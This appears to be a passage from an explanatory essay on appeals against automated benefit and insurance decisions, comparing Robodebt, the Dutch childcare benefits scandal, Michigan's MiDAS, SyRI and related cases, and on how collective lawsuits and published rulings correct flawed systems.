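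This supports the earlier distinction between a reviewer who gives a second opinion on the same file and one who hears something new. An appeals procedure can easily keep reviewers from hearing anything new. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) notes that companies risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue for such shortfalls.

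### Robodebt

Even a reviewer who decides every case correctly may change nothing for the next person. From mid-2016, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only her earnings over a longer period, such as a year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated any gap between the average and the income she had reported as a likely overpayment. She had to repay the money unless she could disprove the overpayment with old payslips.

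Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000. The software divides this by 26 and counts her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, who are the least likely to need benefits for part of a year.

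Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt. He and some of his colleagues decided other cases the same way that year, and the tribunal sent the debts back to the agency to be calculated properly. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's upper tier, where hearings and decisions were public. First-tier rulings on benefits were private, so other claimants and their lawyers could not read them, and the agency went on averaging.

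Institutional checks did no better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better support, but did not find the scheme unlawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

The scheme ended after claimants challenged their debts in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton challenged hers in February 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government recalculated it to zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose alleged debt was under A$3,000. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. On 27 November it agreed to court orders accepting that Amato's debt had no proper basis, much the same conclusion Carney had reached 32 months earlier.

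A class action recovered money for the rest. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of that. The government refunded what it had taken, dropped the remaining claims and paid A$112 million in compensation. After the royal commission reported in 2023, the claimants reopened the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

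### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents had the opposite problem, because the highest administrative court ruled against them for years. The tax authority gave working parents a childcare allowance, but they had to pay part of the cost. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the authority reclaimed the entire allowance. For instance, a mother who received €12,000 and paid €1,200 of her €1,500 share could have to return all €12,000.

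Software contributed to the harm by helping to choose whom to check. The authority used a risk model that considered whether applicants had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The rule that turned a small gap into a huge debt came from officials' reading of the statute. Some district judges ruled for parents, but the Council of State, which hears the final appeal in such cases, accepted the officials' reading and overturned those rulings.

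The Council of State reversed its position in October 2019 and ruled that the authority could consider proportionality. By then the National Ombudsman had published a 2017 report criticising the authority's treatment of more than 200 families, and journalists and two members of parliament had taken up the parents' cause. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed judges as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021, and offered €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. In 2021 the Council acknowledged that it should have changed its position sooner.

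### MiDAS and SyRI

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that compared what claimants and employers had reported and could decide by itself that a claimant had committed fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's pay evenly over weeks in which she had not worked. It sent questions to claimants, often through online accounts they no longer used, and treated those who did not reply as guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds.

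The United Auto Workers union and several claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and that year the agency stopped letting the software decide alone. Under a 2017 settlement, it reviewed its past findings. By the state's figures, about 85% of some 40,000 findings made by software alone were wrong, as were about 44% of some 22,000 findings involving staff. The error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, though the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases.

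The Michigan review avoids the selection problem because it included people who had never appealed. It found that almost everyone the software had accused on its own was innocent, whether or not they had appealed. In Medicare Advantage, appeals had a high success rate, but a random sample found an error rate of about 13%. A high reversal rate is therefore a good reason to check a random sample of decisions, but a poor estimate of the overall error rate. Michigan refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 agreed to pay $20 million more to settle a class action for people whose money it had seized.

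Individual appeals played almost no part in ending SyRI, the Dutch welfare fraud system. SyRI combined data from several agencies, such as tax, benefits and housing records, to flag people in chosen neighbourhoods for investigation. The agencies did not have to tell people that it had flagged them, so they had nothing to contest. Civil liberties groups, the trade union federation FNV and two well-known writers sued the state in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because nobody outside could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

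### When a win changes the system

| | What individual challenges achieved | What changed the system | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Tribunals cancelled debts one at a time, in private | Test cases in the Federal Court | 32 months after Carney's first ruling |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents mostly lost in the highest court | An ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament and a change of mind by the court | Most of a decade |
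| MiDAS | Some claimants won, while many never saw the notice | A federal lawsuit by a union and claimants, and pressure from the press | About two years from launch |
| SyRI | Nothing, since people did not know | A lawsuit by organisations | About two years from filing |

Publishing rulings helps only if they are right. If Carney's rulings had been public, any legal aid lawyer in Australia could have quoted them in later cases, although they would not have bound other tribunal members. In the Netherlands, the Council of State's rulings were public and lower courts normally followed them, so a mistaken reading of the statute affected thousands of families.

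Collective claims changed more, partly because they put the whole system before a judge. The court in The Hague could ask whether anyone was able to check SyRI, which no single flagged household could have raised. Collective claimants can also obtain records. UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of disclosure to the named patients and to whether software had replaced doctors in their cases, but the court refused because the lawsuit concerns everyone whose care the company may have cut short this way. A settlement with one claimant, like the cancellation of Masterton's debt, does not end a class action for the others.

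Sometimes a single case leads an institution to correct the error behind it without a lawsuit. The inspector general's 2022 report describes an insurer that refused to pay for a 74-year-old man's radiation therapy because its system had misread the dates of his approval. His provider complained, and the insurer paid and corrected the system. Another insurer had wrongly refused a bill for physical therapy, and found the programming error responsible only when the investigators asked for the file in a random check. It paid the bill, fixed the error, and said that the same error might have affected 163 other bills.

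American disability benefits show what happens when an agency has no duty to do that. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration stopped paying hundreds of thousands of people. When federal appeals courts rejected its methods, it sometimes paid the claimants who had sued but kept using the same methods on others in the same states, a practice lawyers call nonacquiescence. In 1984 Congress changed the rules for stopping benefits. Regulations from 1990 require the agency to publish a notice when an appeals court's decision conflicts with its policy, explaining how it will apply the decision to similar claims in that region.

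A similar rule for tribunals could require an agency either to appeal a ruling against its method or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. Under such a rule, Australia's government would have had to defend averaging in public in 2017, when the scheme was less than a year old. The rule would have done little for the Dutch parents, because the tax authority could have appealed to the Council of State and won.
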